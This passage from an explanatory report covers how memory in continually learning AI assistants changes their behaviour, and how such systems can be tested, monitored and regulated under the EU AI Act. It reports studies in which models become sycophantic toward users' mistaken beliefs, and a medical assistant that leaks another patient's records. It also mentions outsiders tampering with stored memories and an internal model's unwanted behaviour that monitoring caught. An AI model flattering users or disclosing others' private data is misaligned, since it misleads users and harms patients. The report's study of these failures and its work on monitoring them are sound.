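The main cause seems to be the step that extracts memories, which tends to save what the user believed and leave out the assistant's objection. When the simulated user accepted the correction, Mem0's sycophancy rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Including the assistant's side of the conversation also reduced sycophancy, so better memory software could remove much of the problem. The wording used to present memories to the model contributed too.

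The same mechanism can make a model more accurate. When the simulated user was right, memories corrected 72% to 87% of the model's wrong answers on moral questions. An accountant wants the assistant to follow her corrections when they are right, but it may follow her mistakes as readily.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations from 38 people who had chatted with a model for two weeks. When models received profiles based on these conversations, overly agreeable personal advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. GPT-5.2 was clearly susceptible in the other study, so newer models may not resist the effect, although that study measured something different.

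Outsiders can also tamper with stored memories, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends explicit controls on writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting them.

### Reading, deleting, confining and retesting

Memory therefore changes a tested model's behaviour, but people may still find it easier to supervise than weight updates:

| Where the learning is | Can a person read it? | Can someone delete it? | Can it stay with one user? | Can testers check each change? |
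| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text notes and documents | Usually | Yes, but copies may remain | Yes, in separate stores | On a snapshot, but each user's differs |
| Trained cache | No | As a whole | Yes | On a snapshot, but each user's differs |
| Added weights for each user | No | As a whole | Yes, at extra cost | On a snapshot, but each user's differs |
| Shared weights | No | Only by restoring an old copy or retraining | No | Once for all users |

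The clearest advantage of text memory is that people can read it, but a model's notes may be in a dense shorthand that only the model can follow. Trained caches and the memories in Titans and Hope are numbers rather than text, so they lack this advantage.

Even plain notes can mislead a reader. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that repeated summarising can gradually change the strength of a stored preference. For example, "usually spread large payments" might become "always spread payments", and the accountant would need the original record to notice. She also can't tell how the assistant will behave just by reading its notes, because notes that are harmless individually may be harmful in combination.

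Deleting a document is much easier than removing a lesson from the weights, but it may not be enough if the agent has already used the document in a summary. Deleting the two severance emails, for example, would leave the range in the summary.

Separate memory stores can keep one firm's lessons away from another's, but a firm may also need divisions within its own store. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that keeps notes on all of a practice's patients. When a diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant retrieves another diabetic patient's records and includes details from them in its reply.

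Shared weights are easier to retest than separate notes for each user. If Cursor releases a model every five hours, it needs about five rounds of tests a day, and each round covers all its users. A million users with separate notes have, in effect, a million slightly different systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to retest general-purpose systems after every step. They propose putting a system through long simulated use before release, pausing its learning at intervals to test it, and training monitors to forecast how it will change. They accept that this might fail if small differences in experience lead to large differences in behaviour, as small differences in the atmosphere can lead to very different weather.

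Repeated testing is more practical for a narrow system. *LiSA* (2026) describes a safety filter that decides whether to allow or refuse requests. The filter updates its memory after each simulated day, and the researchers then test it on a fixed set of cases that it never learns from.

Software can also check text memory before each reply. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the retrieved notes and predicts whether they will cause a violation. It caught 97% of violations in the medical practice and 98% in the university office, but judging by its scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. After a warning, the software can remove the suspect notes or answer without memory, whereas it can't remove or bypass a single lesson in shared weights.

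### Rules for systems that change after release

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system includes those that may adapt after deployment, and *Article 96* requires the European Commission to write guidelines on "substantial modification". Compliance Kit's *Substantial Modification (EU AI Act)*, a practitioner's guide, defines this as a change after a system reaches the market that affects its intended purpose or its conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements). The provider then needs a new assessment. The guide's examples include retraining a high-risk system on new data.

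Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A provider could therefore get advance approval for learning within stated limits, though it would have to predict what the system might learn.

How the rule applies to memory is less clear. The definition refers to a change in the system, which is broader than a change in its weights, so a growing file of notes might qualify if it altered the system's behaviour enough. The guidelines could settle this, but CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing them. The law firm Arthur Cox gives 2 December 2027 as the new compliance date for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. The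 high-risk category would probably include an assistant that ranks job applicants but not one that only does bookkeeping.

Other proposals rely more on supervision after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests logging what a system learns and retesting it if it changes too much from the version that passed. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also recommends considering monitoring, because a safe model could lose its safety training by accident or through malicious data. Monitoring has already caught a problem that existing tests missed. In July 2026, OpenAI described unwanted behaviour by an internal model built to work alone for long periods. The company noticed the behaviour during limited use, paused access and wrote new tests before restoring it.

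In a 2026 column in Mint, a partner at the law firm Trilegal proposes making firms that use continually learning models strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions they had taken. Developers would be protected once they had built safeguards that survive further learning. The column compares this to electricity, where the supplier's responsibility ends at the meter. But a firm can't inspect what its model has learned in its weights the way an electrician can inspect a household's wiring. Under such a law, a small firm would have a strong reason to choose an assistant that keeps what it learns in readable notes.
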